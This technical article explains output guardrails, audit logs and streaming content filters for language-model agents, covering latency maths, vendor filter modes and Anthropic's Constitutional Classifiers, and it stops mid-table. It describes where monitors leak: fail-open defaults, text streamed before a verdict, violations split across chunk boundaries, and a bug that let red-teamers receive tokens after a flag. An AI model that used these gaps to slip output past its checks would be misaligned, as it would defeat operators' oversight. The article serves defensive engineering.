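# Output guardrails and audit logs for deployed language-model agents, and what is lost when checks run in the background

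## Where a check can sit in an agent's run, and what it costs to wait for it

A language model is a program that generates text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. It can request a search, a database query or a payment, and the software around it carries out the request and returns the result. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and move money, and they commonly add two safeguards. An output guardrail checks something the model has already produced, either an answer to a user or a request to use a tool. An audit log is a lasting record of what the agent received, produced and did, which others can use later to establish what happened.

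Checks take time, and usually a user is waiting. Operators therefore often run them in the background, so a customer may read the answer, or a payment may go out, before the check finishes. How much this matters depends on where the check comes in the agent's work, how long it takes, and what the agent can do in the meantime.

### One refund, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The model produces either a final response or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final response.

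Now take a customer who writes to a shop's support agent. Her lamp arrived broken and she wants her money back.

1. The software sends the model her message, along with the shop's instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model generates a tool call to look up the order.
3. The software runs the lookup and appends the result.
4. The model generates a second tool call, to refund £40.
5. The software calls the payment system, and the money moves.
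6. The model generates a plain answer ("Your refund is on its way"), the software shows it to the customer, and the loop ends.

All of this together is one run, and the ordered sequence of messages, tool calls and results within it is the run's trajectory.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open specification for enforcing rules on agents, lists eight points where a check can be inserted, and the refund run contains all of them. Four occur once per run: at start-up, on the customer's message before the model sees it, on the final answer before it leaves, and at shutdown. Two more occur each time the model generates, one on the full text about to go in and one on the response before the software acts on it. The last two occur with each tool call, one before the tool runs and one after, when a check can read the result before it goes back to the model. The refund run has three generations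 and two tool calls, which makes fourteen places for a check. At any of them, the software can call outside code to record the event, to rule on it, or both. Programmers call such a place a hook.

For the shop, the most important place for a check is between steps 4 and 5. A check there is an output guardrail because the model has already generated the call, so the check's time is added to the generation time. It still runs before the tool does, and so before the payment. A rejection does not have to end the run. In Anthropic's agent software, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

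A check on the final answer can't stop the payment, because the money has already gone by step 6. Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for models and agents, offers checks on user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output. In an example from its documentation, an agent's owner has set the violence filter for input and output only, so Foundry doesn't scan the tool calls or tool responses. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar gap in OpenAI's own toolkit, where output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. It advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

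### Three timings

A blocking check must finish before the software shows the output or carries out the action. If the model takes time *L* to generate its output and the check takes time *g* to read all of it, the user waits *L* + *g*. A background, or asynchronous, check runs after delivery or separately from it, so the user waits *L*, but the check can only report or trigger a later response.

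A concurrent check runs while the output is being sent and can cut it off. Vstorm's *Async Guardrails*, the documentation of a software library, gives the total time as the larger of *g* and *L*, but that holds for a check on the user's request, which can start when the model does. A check on output can't start until the model has written something. Suppose the output comes in *n* equal pieces, one every *L*/*n* seconds, and checking each piece takes *p* seconds. If *p* is shorter than *L*/*n*, the checker finishes each piece before the next arrives, so only the last check adds to the total, which is *L* + *p*. If *p* is longer, pieces queue up behind a single checker and the total becomes *L*/*n* + *np*. With a slow check and short pieces, this can take longer than blocking.

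Here are the three placements for an answer that takes 4 seconds and comes in 20 pieces. Checking the whole answer takes 0.6 seconds, and checking one piece takes 0.05 seconds.

| Timing | Time until the output is complete | In the example | What can get out unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | *L* + *g* | 4.6 s | Nothing |
| Concurrent | *L* + *p* | 4.05 s | A few pieces |
| Background | *L* | 4 s | Everything, until someone learns of it |

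The table understates the effect of a blocking check on the many applications that stream, meaning they show text as the model generates it. In the example, a streaming user would see the first piece of text after 0.2 seconds, but a blocking check on the whole answer withholds all of it for 4.6 seconds. The total wait grows by only 15%, while the time to first token (the wait for the first piece of text) becomes 23 times as long. Some products put speed first. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for companies' model traffic, skips its output guardrails on streamed responses because they need the complete text.

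The slower a concurrent check is relative to the stream, the more it lets out. If the check takes 0.05 seconds, the user has seen only the bad piece when its verdict arrives. If it takes 0.5 seconds, and there are enough checkers to avoid a queue, she has seen three pieces. That may be tolerable for a rude sentence, but it is enough to expose a password.

A tool call cannot be divided in this way. A payment, for example, either goes out or does not, so a check that runs alongside it may finish too late to stop it. By default, OpenAI's toolkit runs its checks on user input alongside the model and its tool calls, so a quick tool can finish before the check does. Developers can make the model wait for the check where they think starting without it is too risky.

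With a background check, the exposure lasts for the whole detection delay, which is the time from a harmful output or action until a report of it reaches a person or system that can respond. This is often much longer than *g*. If a check finishes in two seconds but writes its finding to a page that an employee opens an hour later, the delay is an hour. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) reports a time of 3.75 seconds per step for an agent. At that pace, an agent would take 960 steps in the hour, not counting the time its tools need.

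### What kinds of check there are, and how fast

So how large is *g*? Published figures range over about five orders of magnitude, from a few hundredths of a millisecond to several seconds.

Pattern rules are the fastest checks. They are fixed tests for things like a forbidden word or the format of a card number. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), a check of this type took 0.24 milliseconds on average. Testing whether a response is well formed can be even faster. It took between 0.03 and 0.22 milliseconds in *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026), where small models needed 220 to 390 milliseconds to generate the response itself. There is no reason to run such checks in the background to save time. However, they find only what somebody has written a rule for, so a rule that stops refunds above £100 cannot tell whether the story about the lamp is consistent.

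Small classifiers, which are models trained only to give a verdict, take tens of milliseconds. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds for one in production, excluding network time. Its classifier emits a single token, allow or block, so it spends almost all of that time reading the text. Larger classifiers, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, took 50 to 90 milliseconds in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026). That paper also tested a probe, a small calculation on numbers the main model computes anyway, which added only about 4 milliseconds.

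An operator can also ask a second general-purpose language model to judge the text. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that this took between 1.5 and 5.9 seconds per item. The items were incoming prompts, but judging an answer is the same sort of work. For a short answer, the check may well take longer than generating the answer did. Some researchers use a whole agent as the guard, and *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that one such agent took about eight times as long per check as a guard model.

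Guards differ in speed largely because some write out more text than others. *RealGuard* (2026) compares its own guard model, which keeps its reasoning internal, with an earlier model of the same size that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The earlier model took 792 milliseconds and the new one took 57. The new one was also slightly better at detecting harmful requests, so a slower check isn't necessarily more accurate. It can be more informative, though. The guard that Chen and colleagues built gives a reason for its verdict and, when the verdict is uncertain, a question for the user. It took 1.57 seconds per step, while Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that returned only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15.

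In an agent, this delay recurs at every step. The 50 cases that Chen and colleagues timed contained 277 tool steps, about 5.5 each, so their guard added nearly 9 seconds to a run in which the agent itself took about 21. *StepGuard* (2026) reports a much shorter delay of 0.6 seconds per check. With 4.22 checks per task, that adds 2.53 seconds, or 7% of the task's time. Chen and colleagues report 42% for their guard, but they divide by the agent's time alone. As a share of total time, it is about 30%. The remaining difference arises because *StepGuard*'s checks were faster and its tasks were longer, at roughly 35 seconds each.

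### Wrong, broken or slow

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a check flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are truly harmful. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports results on a test set of 397 violations and 238 harmless cases. A model without training for the task flagged 336 of the violations (85% recall) and 85 of the harmless cases, so 336 of its 421 flags were right (80% precision). The trained guard flagged 391 violations and one harmless case.

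That near-perfect precision would fall in a live service where violations are rare, because almost two thirds of the test set were violations. If one answer in a thousand were harmful, the trained guard would catch about 98 of the 100 harmful answers among 100,000. At one false alarm per 238 harmless cases, it would also flag about 420 harmless answers. Its precision would drop to 19%, and as a blocking check it would withhold about four harmless answers for every harmful one.

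False alarms also add up over a run. Chen and colleagues' guard asked for needless confirmation on 5% of the steps it should have let through. At that rate, if errors are independent, about one in four runs with five or six such steps would include at least one needless request. The rate rose to 16% on an email service that was not in the guard's training data. Recall measured over a whole run can also mislead. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts an unsafe trajectory as caught if the guard intervenes at least once before the end, even if a payment has already gone through by then.

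When a check breaks, the software can either release the output anyway (failing open) or hold it back (failing closed). If the check crashes on one request in a thousand, then over 100,000 answers, failing open sends out 100 unchecked, while failing closed leaves 100 customers without an answer. OpenAI recommends failing closed for sensitive cybersecurity work when a review times out or becomes unavailable. A background check in effect always fails open, because the output has already gone out by the time the check breaks.

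A slow check becomes a failed one when it exceeds the operator's time limit. Averages hide tail latency, the delay on the slowest requests. A small classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) had a median latency of 41 milliseconds, but its slowest 1% of requests took 326 or more. With a limit of 300 milliseconds, the check would therefore fail, open or closed, on at least one request in a hundred. In a run with ten checks, the chance of hitting the slowest 1% at least once is nearly one in ten.

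Vendors' figures for added delay also need scrutiny because they can leave out the time spent checking output. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the security company Neural Trust, sensibly compares the time within which 95% of requests finish (the 95th percentile) with and without the firewall. But it counts a request as finished when the model begins its output, so the comparison excludes any delay from checking that output.

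### The guardrail and the log

A guardrail evaluates an output and a log keeps the evidence, but the distinction is not always sharp. The firewall of Vendrell Farreny and colleagues can block, redact, or only raise an alert. A check that only raises an alert is in practice a log entry that includes a judgment.

Guardrails and audit logs depend on each other. If the software does not record a verdict, nobody can audit it afterwards. When a customer complains that the shop refused her refund, the shop needs to know what call the model generated, which rule rejected it and when. The guardrail also relies on the record to make decisions. Under Microsoft's specification, each check is independent, and the surrounding software has to supply any information the rule requires about earlier tool calls or approvals. For example, a rule that allows one refund per order can't work unless the software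 has kept track of previous refunds.

A log alone does not stop anything. Suppose the support agent mistakenly starts refunding £40 to the same account every ten minutes from six on a Friday evening, and the log records each refund correctly. An employee who opens the log at nine on Monday morning will find 378 refunds, worth £15,120.

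## Cloud content filters: holding text back or checking it as it appears

A company can use the content filters that cloud providers offer with the models they host, or run guardrail software published by another firm, instead of building its own output guardrail. Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and NVIDIA each let developers either hold streamed text until it passes a check or check it as it appears. Their products differ in how much text they hold, how late a verdict can arrive, and which functions stop working in the second, faster mode.

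### Holding text until it passes

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a set of classifiers scores every answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers can add others, such as one that recognises known song lyrics and articles. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes what happens by default when an answer streams:

1. The service collects the model's text in a buffer instead of sending it.
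2. The classifiers read the buffered text.
3. If the text passes, the service sends it to the user as one piece and starts filling the buffer again.
4. If the text fails, the service blocks it and returns an error.

While the filter is working, the user gets the answer in bursts, each of which has passed a check. But the filter fails open, meaning that if it is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without it, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response still carries the usual success code, and the only sign of trouble is an error message in the field for the filter's results. A developer whose code doesn't check that field will mistake an unfiltered answer for one that passed.

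Microsoft estimates that a guardrail adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it runs. Foundry could check the refund run at six points, which would add 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. The user also waits for the buffer to fill, and with a buffer of any useful size this is most of the wait, because a model writing 50 tokens a second produces only five in 100 milliseconds.

Amazon's equivalent is Bedrock Guardrails, part of the service through which its cloud division, AWS, offers models. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls the default mode synchronous. In this mode, the service holds one or more chunks of the response and scans them before sending them on.

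Developers can add OpenAI's Guardrails library or NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails to their own applications. Both hold back the whole answer by default. NeMo Guardrails can also hold back one piece at a time, 200 tokens by default. If a developer requests a stream without setting up the output checks for streaming, NeMo Guardrails returns an error. This is safer than skipping the checks, as TrueFoundry's gateway does.

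### Sending text first

Microsoft calls its faster option the asynchronous filter, but it is a concurrent check. The service sends each token to the user as the model generates it, while the classifiers run alongside. When they find a violation, they signal it and the service stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees the signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, or five seconds of output at 50 tokens per second.

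In one of Microsoft's sample streams, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the service begins to stream them. Two filter messages then arrive, both covering characters 65 to 1,056, counted from the start of the prompt. One clears the passage of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, while the other identifies it as protected text and ends the stream. By then the service has sent 991 characters, almost the full window.

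In a second sample, the answer passes, but the last filter result arrives after the service has sent its usual message that generation has stopped. A program that emails the answer to a customer as soon as it receives the stop message would send it before the last result arrives.

In Amazon's asynchronous mode, the service sends chunks as they become available and scans them in the background. Once a scan finds inappropriate content, the service blocks the chunks that follow, but AWS gives no limit on how much can go out first. With streaming on, OpenAI's library finishes its checks on the user's input, then sends the answer while the output checks run in parallel. OpenAI warns that violating content may briefly appear, and its *Streaming vs Blocking* gives no limit on how much. NVIDIA's software runs its output checks each time a piece is complete, so the delay depends on the size of the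 piece and the speed of the check.

The defaults also matter, because many developers won't change them. Azure and Bedrock hold each piece of streamed text until it has been checked, unless the developer selects the fast mode. OpenAI's library has no option to hold individual pieces, so with streaming on, users can see text before it has been checked. NVIDIA has that option, but its *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives "true" as the default for `stream_first`, which sends text to the user before checking it.

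### What stops working in the fast mode

AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII is personally identifiable information) describes two ways to respond when the filter finds, for example, an email address. The service can block the whole answer, or replace the address with the label {EMAIL} and let the rest through. This replacement, called masking, doesn't work in the faster asynchronous mode, because the software can't replace an address that has already reached the user. One of Amazon's examples is a service that summarises customers' conversations with support staff. Masking removes the names and keeps the summary useful. In asynchronous mode, the company can have the stream cut off, but only after the first name has reached the user.

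Even in synchronous mode, Amazon's filter for personal data checks only text, and skips the arguments of tool calls and the results that tools return. If a model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, the address goes into the file unmasked. When an operator has turned on invocation logging, the log keeps the original request, including any personal data that the filter masked before the model received it.

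Microsoft's fast mode keeps all the filters but can reduce a customer's legal protection. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over model output, but it warns that text its filter flags only after sending may not be covered. In the "Hey Jude" example, the customer could have shown a user 991 characters of a protected song and then had to deal with any claim without Microsoft's help.

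The slower mode can lack a check that the faster one has. Microsoft offers groundedness detection only for streamed answers. This check tests whether an answer agrees with the source documents given to the model.

| Product | What it holds by default | What goes out unchecked in the fast mode | How late the verdict can come | What the fast mode loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure | Each piece | Every token | Within about 1,000 characters | Possibly copyright cover |
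| AWS, Bedrock | One or more chunks | Every chunk, until a scan finds a violation | No stated limit | Masking of personal data |
| OpenAI, Guardrails library | The whole answer | Text sent before a check reports | No stated limit | Full check before display |
| NVIDIA, NeMo Guardrails | The whole answer, until streaming is on | The current piece, and possibly some text after it | When the check on the piece ends | Full check before display |

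A gateway between the application and the cloud can change these timings again. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* documentation says that its gateway, by default, withholds the entire stream until one Bedrock scan has passed it, then delivers the answer all at once. In the alternative "audit mode", the stream continues during the scan. Portkey, another gateway, has output guardrails that act as background checks on streamed answers, because they run only after the stream has finished. Portkey then sends the results as an extra message and leaves the application to act on them.

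Developers may also change when the filter checks text without thinking of it as a safety decision. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, covers Azure streams that arrive slowly and in big chunks. It lists a fix reported by users, switching the content filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter". A buffered filter produces the big chunks, so the fix works by releasing text before the filter has cleared it.

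### One answer, timed three ways

Suppose a model writes a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second, which takes 10 seconds. The software checks the answer in 200-token pieces, and each check takes 0.3 seconds. For simplicity, suppose also that checking the whole answer at once takes 0.3 seconds and that the model starts writing immediately.

| Design | First text appears | Answer is complete | Text on screen that has not passed a check when a stop arrives |
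|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 10.3 s | 10.3 s | None |
| Hold each piece | 4.3 s | 10.3 s | None |
| Send text first | At once | 10 s | Up to 215 tokens |

Holding the answer back one piece at a time lets the user start reading six seconds earlier than holding back all of it, though the full answer arrives no sooner. The first 200 tokens appear at 4.3 seconds, the next 200 at 8.3 and the last 100 at 10.3.

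If the software sends text before checking it, the check on the first piece begins when the 200th token appears, at 4 seconds. The check takes 0.3 seconds, during which the model writes 15 more tokens. If the check fails, the user already has 215 tokens on her screen, and a violation in the first words has been there for over four seconds.

A violation in the last piece can't be stopped at all. The model finishes the answer at 10 seconds, but the verdict on tokens 401 to 500 arrives at 10.3, when the complete answer is already on the screen. The same is true of any answer shorter than one piece. Two hundred tokens is about 150 English words, and many customer-service replies are shorter than that. For those replies, a check that runs after sending is a background check, even if the setting has another name.

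NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* lists early detection as a benefit of turning streaming on and delayed detection as a risk of turning it off. Streaming does detect violations sooner, but early detection protects the user only if the software also holds the text back. In the example above, if the 100th token contains a violation, the streaming check finds it at 4.3 seconds, when the user has already seen it. The check on the whole answer finds it at 10.3 seconds, before the user has seen any text. Without holding text back, early detection only saves the computation needed to generate the rest of the answer.

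### What NVIDIA measured

NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that streaming cut the mean time to first token by 85% across 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 3.68 seconds to 0.55. The waits also varied much less, and the longest was 0.93 seconds with streaming, compared with 7.42 without. NVIDIA describes its timing script as "very basic", and 20 requests is a small sample, but the difference is too big to be due to chance.

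NVIDIA ran the test with `stream_first` on, which sends text out before checking it. The measured gain therefore comes from no longer waiting for either the rest of the answer or the guardrail. NVIDIA did not report the speed when every piece has to pass the check before it is sent. The gain would certainly be smaller in that case, and an answer of fewer than 200 tokens would gain nothing, since the buffer would hold all of it until the end.

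NVIDIA's accounts of the setting conflict. *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes tokens reaching the user as the model generates them, while the software also collects them for the check. In the configuration guide, the software collects 200 tokens, sends them, and then checks them. In the worked example, this second procedure would show the first text at 4 seconds instead of 4.3, but saving 0.3 seconds doesn't justify showing the user 200 unchecked tokens.

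The measurement fits the first account better. GPT-4o would have had to generate more than 360 tokens a second for 200 tokens to be collected and sent within 0.55 seconds. Very short answers could also have arrived that quickly, but then unstreamed answers would be unlikely to average 3.68 seconds. Developers who rely on the setting should test which behaviour their version has, because the two differ by several seconds.

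### Small pieces and missing context

Using smaller pieces would reduce both the wait and the exposure. With 50 tokens per piece in the same example, the first text would appear after 1.3 seconds if the software held each piece until it was checked. If it sent each piece before checking it, at most 65 tokens would be exposed at a time instead of 215. However, the software would have to run ten checks on the answer instead of three, and each check would have less text to work with.

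Some violations can't be detected in a short passage. "Mix the two and leave them overnight" could come from a bread recipe or from instructions for a poison. A figure in a financial summary may look wrong only when read with a sentence 100 tokens earlier. NVIDIA recommends pieces of 200 to 256 tokens for checks such as detecting hallucinations (invented claims), and warns that pieces of 128 tokens can miss violations that span two pieces. Detecting personal data also requires context. AWS notes that a string of digits might be an encryption key or a user ID depending on the surrounding text, and advises against giving its detector single words or short phrases.

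NVIDIA's remedy is to check each piece together with the end of the previous one, by default its last 50 tokens. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200, the second 151 to 400, and the third 351 to 500. The user still receives each token only once.

With an overlap of *o* tokens, any passage of up to *o* + 1 tokens that crosses a single boundary falls wholly within one check. NVIDIA's default overlap of 50 tokens gives a limit of 51, enough for a card number or a sentence of ordinary length. A longer passage may not fit within any single check. If a harmful 100-token paragraph runs from token 120 to token 219, the first check covers only its first 81 tokens and the second covers only its last 69.

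Even with overlapping checks, a filter that holds every piece until it is checked can release part of a violation. Suppose a card number has eight digits on each side of the boundary between two pieces. The first check covers only the first eight digits, which look harmless, so the filter releases them. The second check covers the whole number and blocks the rest, but the user already has the first half. A developer could prevent this for short passages by holding back the last 50 tokens of each piece until the next check has passed. In the worked example, the first text would still appear at 4.3 seconds, but tokens 151 to 200 would wait until 8.3 seconds.

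Another option is to check the whole answer so far each time. This gives the checker all the earlier context, but it reads far more text. For a 500-token answer checked every 200 tokens, it would read 200, then 400, then 500 tokens, or 1,100 in total, compared with 600 using NVIDIA's overlap. Checking every 50 tokens would raise the total to 2,750. For *n* equal pieces of *c* tokens, the checker reads *cn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, so the work grows roughly with the square of the answer's length.

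### Classifiers trained on unfinished text

A classifier can avoid the rereading if it keeps its intermediate results and updates its classification with each new token. It also needs training for partial text, because developers usually train safety classifiers on complete answers, and a classifier that works well on those may do badly on text that breaks off mid-sentence.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) addresses this mismatch with a "streaming content monitor". The researchers built FineHarm, a data set of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs with labels for individual tokens and whole responses, and trained the monitor on both kinds of label. After reading, on average, the first 18% of a response, the monitor reached a macro F1 score above 0.95, comparable to classifiers that read the full response. F1 combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1, and macro F1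 averages the scores for harmful and harmless responses.

For an answer of 500 tokens, 18% is 90 tokens, or 1.8 seconds of output in the worked example. This average depends heavily on where the harm begins. A classifier can almost immediately recognise a response that opens by agreeing to explain how to make a weapon. But if a support agent writes 400 harmless tokens and then prints another customer's address, no classifier can find the violation in the first 90. Early-stopping results for one kind of harm are therefore weak evidence about the other.

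Qwen3Guard (2025), a family of guard models from Alibaba, includes a version for streaming. This version adds a classification layer that rates each token as the main model produces it and can label the content safe, controversial or unsafe. The "controversial" label lets an operator decide how strict to be about borderline material without training a new model. Anthropic also uses classifiers that score answers as the model generates them.

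False alarms add up over tokens as they do over an agent's steps. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless token in 100,000, and the software stops the answer at the first flag, about one in 200 harmless 500-token answers would end early, again assuming independent errors. Requiring two flags in a row would remove many of these errors and add only one token of delay. But some errors occur because the text so far is ambiguous. "The easiest way to hide income from the tax office is" may continue with a method, or with a warning that every method is a crime. A classifier that has to decide before the sentence ends will sometimes be wrong, and a short buffer would let it check the rest of the sentence first.

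### Taking text back

When a check fails after the text has been sent, the service stops the stream, but the text already on the screen stays there unless the application removes it. Microsoft strongly recommends that applications use the filter's messages and add their own protections, such as redacting content. NVIDIA leaves how to handle text already shown to whoever calls its software.

The application needs to know what to remove. Microsoft's filter messages mark the start and end of the flagged passage only coarsely. In the "Hey Jude" sample, the range covered all 991 characters. An application might therefore have to delete several harmless sentences along with a bad one. NVIDIA's error message names the check that failed but gives no position, so an application that has not kept its own count of the pieces has to guess what to remove or delete everything.

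Fast removal can help an ordinary reader, who will probably not have read most of the answer before the application deletes it. In the worked example, 215 tokens come to about 160 words, and someone who reads four words a second gets through about 17 of them in the 4.3 seconds before the verdict. The application can also leave the deleted passage out of the conversation history so the model does not build on it in its next answer.

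Removing text after it appears does much less to protect short secrets, because someone can read a password or an account number in a second and still know it after it is removed. NVIDIA suggests that financial institutions use its streaming mode to block unauthorised disclosure of account details. With `stream_first` on, an account number would be on the customer's screen before the check on it began, so a bank would want that setting off.

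Deleting text from the page after it appears also doesn't stop a user who is trying to get harmful material out of the model, because she can record the stream as it arrives. To keep the material from her, the service has to hold it back.

Software that receives the stream may act on the text immediately, and removing the text from the screen does not undo those actions. A voice assistant may already have spoken the sentence, and a program that runs each line of code as it arrives may already have deleted a file.

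## Classifiers that must approve the output: what they catch and what they cost

Nobody can undo a spoken sentence or a deleted file, so where such outcomes matter, the check has to finish before the agent speaks or acts. Every user then waits for it, including the vast majority whose answers are harmless. The wait is worthwhile only if the check stops most harmful outputs and seldom blocks harmless ones. Anthropic has published figures on both for two generations of classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

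### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules that set out which content to restrict and which related content to permit. In their chemical weapons example, the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Without the permitted list, the classifier would refuse too many harmless requests.

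The researchers turned the rules into training examples in five steps:

1. A language model writes questions that cover the categories in the constitution. The researchers used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had not trained to avoid harmful answers.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to the questions.
3. Another model removes any examples in which the first one refused anyway.
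4. Software produces variants of what remains, for example by translating or paraphrasing it.
5. The researchers add harmless material from contractors and fine-tune a language model (train it further) on the whole set.

The researchers ask for either a harmful or a harmless text, so each example comes with its label and nobody has to grade thousands of answers by hand. To cover a new danger, they edit the rules and run the steps again. But the classifier learns largely from invented conversations, which may differ from real ones.

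The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the output. After every token, the output classifier scored how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. The service stopped the stream once a score passed a threshold.

To train it, the researchers minimised a loss, a number that grows as the scores get worse. For an answer of *T* tokens, let *y* be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *p*ₜ be the score after *t* tokens. The loss is

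λ·*N* + *B*(*y*, *p*₁) + *B*(*y*, *p*₂) + … + *B*(*y*, *p*_T).

*B* is the binary cross-entropy, which is −ln *p*ₜ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one. If the answer is harmful, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while 0.1 adds 2.30. *N* is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The researchers include it, with weight λ, to keep the classifier from fitting the harm labels too narrowly.

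Since the sum runs over every token, training raises the score from the first word of a harmful answer, even if that word is "Sure". Many harmless answers also begin with "Sure", so at that point the classifier can at best estimate how often such openings lead to harmful answers. The score becomes informative only as the answer continues.

The service also can't undo a stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the first three tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The user loses the rest of the answer at the second token, even though the third score is below the threshold. Sharma and colleagues therefore tried training on the highest score so far instead of each score separately, and found that this improved performance.

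A classifier that correctly flags text can still fail to protect anyone if the software around it keeps sending output. During testing, one participant seemed to have beaten the system completely, but the researchers found that the classifier had flagged the text correctly. A software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, which is about 96 words, or two and a half seconds of output at 50 tokens a second.

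### What the first version cost

The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of requests that Claude refused on Anthropic's consumer service by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% for the model without them.

Sharma and colleagues also had people spend more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat an earlier prototype of the system, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. That prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version. The low refusal figure and the human testing results come from different classifiers, so it would be wrong to quote them as one result.

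The 23.7% is extra computing. A classifier that checks text as fast as the model produces it adds almost no delay, but the operator still pays for the hardware. For a large AI company, almost a quarter more computing is a strong reason to look for a cheaper method.

### Reading the answer with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. This increased the compute required, but some answers make sense only alongside the question. For example, "Use the second one, but double the amount" could be about fertiliser for tomatoes or about something much more harmful, and a classifier that sees only the answer can't tell which.

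This increased the computation the classifiers needed by about half, because a larger model now had to read the output, but the system held up better against testers' attacks. The researchers counted a serious failure when a tester's method drew out answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The old design had 13 such failures in 695,000 test queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000.

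That halves the rate, but two failures are very little evidence. If the designs were equally robust and failures were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new design would still occur about a quarter of the time. Cases like the fertiliser support reading both sides of the exchange as much as the count does.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues put a small classifier in front of the large one. The small one reads everything, and the large one reads only what the small one flags. Suppose the cheap check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and the cheap one flags a share *q* of the traffic. The average cost is then

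*c*₁ + *q*·*c*₂.

If the first check uses *c*₁ = 1% of the compute needed to generate the answer, the second uses *c*₂ = 50%, and *q* = 5% of exchanges go on to the second check, the two stages add 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.5% on average. Running the second check alone on every exchange would add 50%. The two-stage design uses less compute as long as *q* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, which is 98% here.

Anthropic's figures were less extreme. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The total per exchange is therefore 0.33*c*₂ + 0.10*c*₂ = 0.43*c*₂. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, as the researchers report, so halving the second stage's compute would cut the total by only 12%.

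The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from having two stages. The researchers had also moved to a newer model for the second stage and made other improvements, and the updated second stage alone used three times less compute than the exchange classifier. The cascade therefore accounts for a factor of 1.8, while the formula predicts 2.3. Either "a third" and "10%" were rounded down, or running two classifiers adds overhead that the formula leaves out.

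There is a price in recall. The system blocks a harmful answer only if the first stage flags it and the second stage agrees. Let *r*₁ be the share of harmful answers that the first stage flags, and *s* the share of those that the second stage then flags as well. Overall recall is

*r* = *r*₁ × *s*,

and because *s* can't be more than 1, *r* can't be more than *r*₁. Take 1,000 harmful answers, of which the first stage flags 900. If the second stage recognises 98% of those, the system blocks 882. A perfect second stage would raise this to 900 and no further, because the other 100 never reach it.

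False-alarm rates multiply in the same way, which is the attraction of the design. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless answers and the second stage wrongly confirms 2% of those, users lose only 0.1% of harmless answers. The first stage can therefore use a low threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs low enough to flag the vast majority of the harmful examples from their internal tests. But a lower threshold also raises *q*, and so increases the compute used by the second stage. A first stage is useful only if it can catch nearly everything harmful without flagging most of the traffic.

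### Using what the model has already computed

The first stage used 77% of the compute, so the researchers turned to linear probes for one that used less. Probes need almost no extra compute because they work on activations, numbers the main model already computes. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability.

But a single odd token can produce a very high score. To deal with this in training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of tokens. Suppose the window is 16 tokens, scores above zero count as harmful, and an ordinary harmless token scores −4. One outlier of +10 raises the average only to about −3, so the text isn't flagged. If the text turns harmful and every new token scores +4, the average reaches zero after eight tokens. A service that applied the same average during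 generation would therefore detect the harmful text about 0.16 seconds later at 50 tokens a second.

They also changed which tokens count most in training. The 2025 loss applied the label "harmful" to every token of a harmful answer, including the innocent opening. The new loss gives more weight to the tokens that best reveal the harm, so the probe can confidently rate an opening as harmless and change its rating when the content changes.

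In the final system, a probe screens everything, and the second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The probe and the classifier tend to pick up different signals, so they do better together than either does alone.

| System | Computing cost, with the exchange classifier as 1 | Serious failures per million test queries |
|---|---|---|
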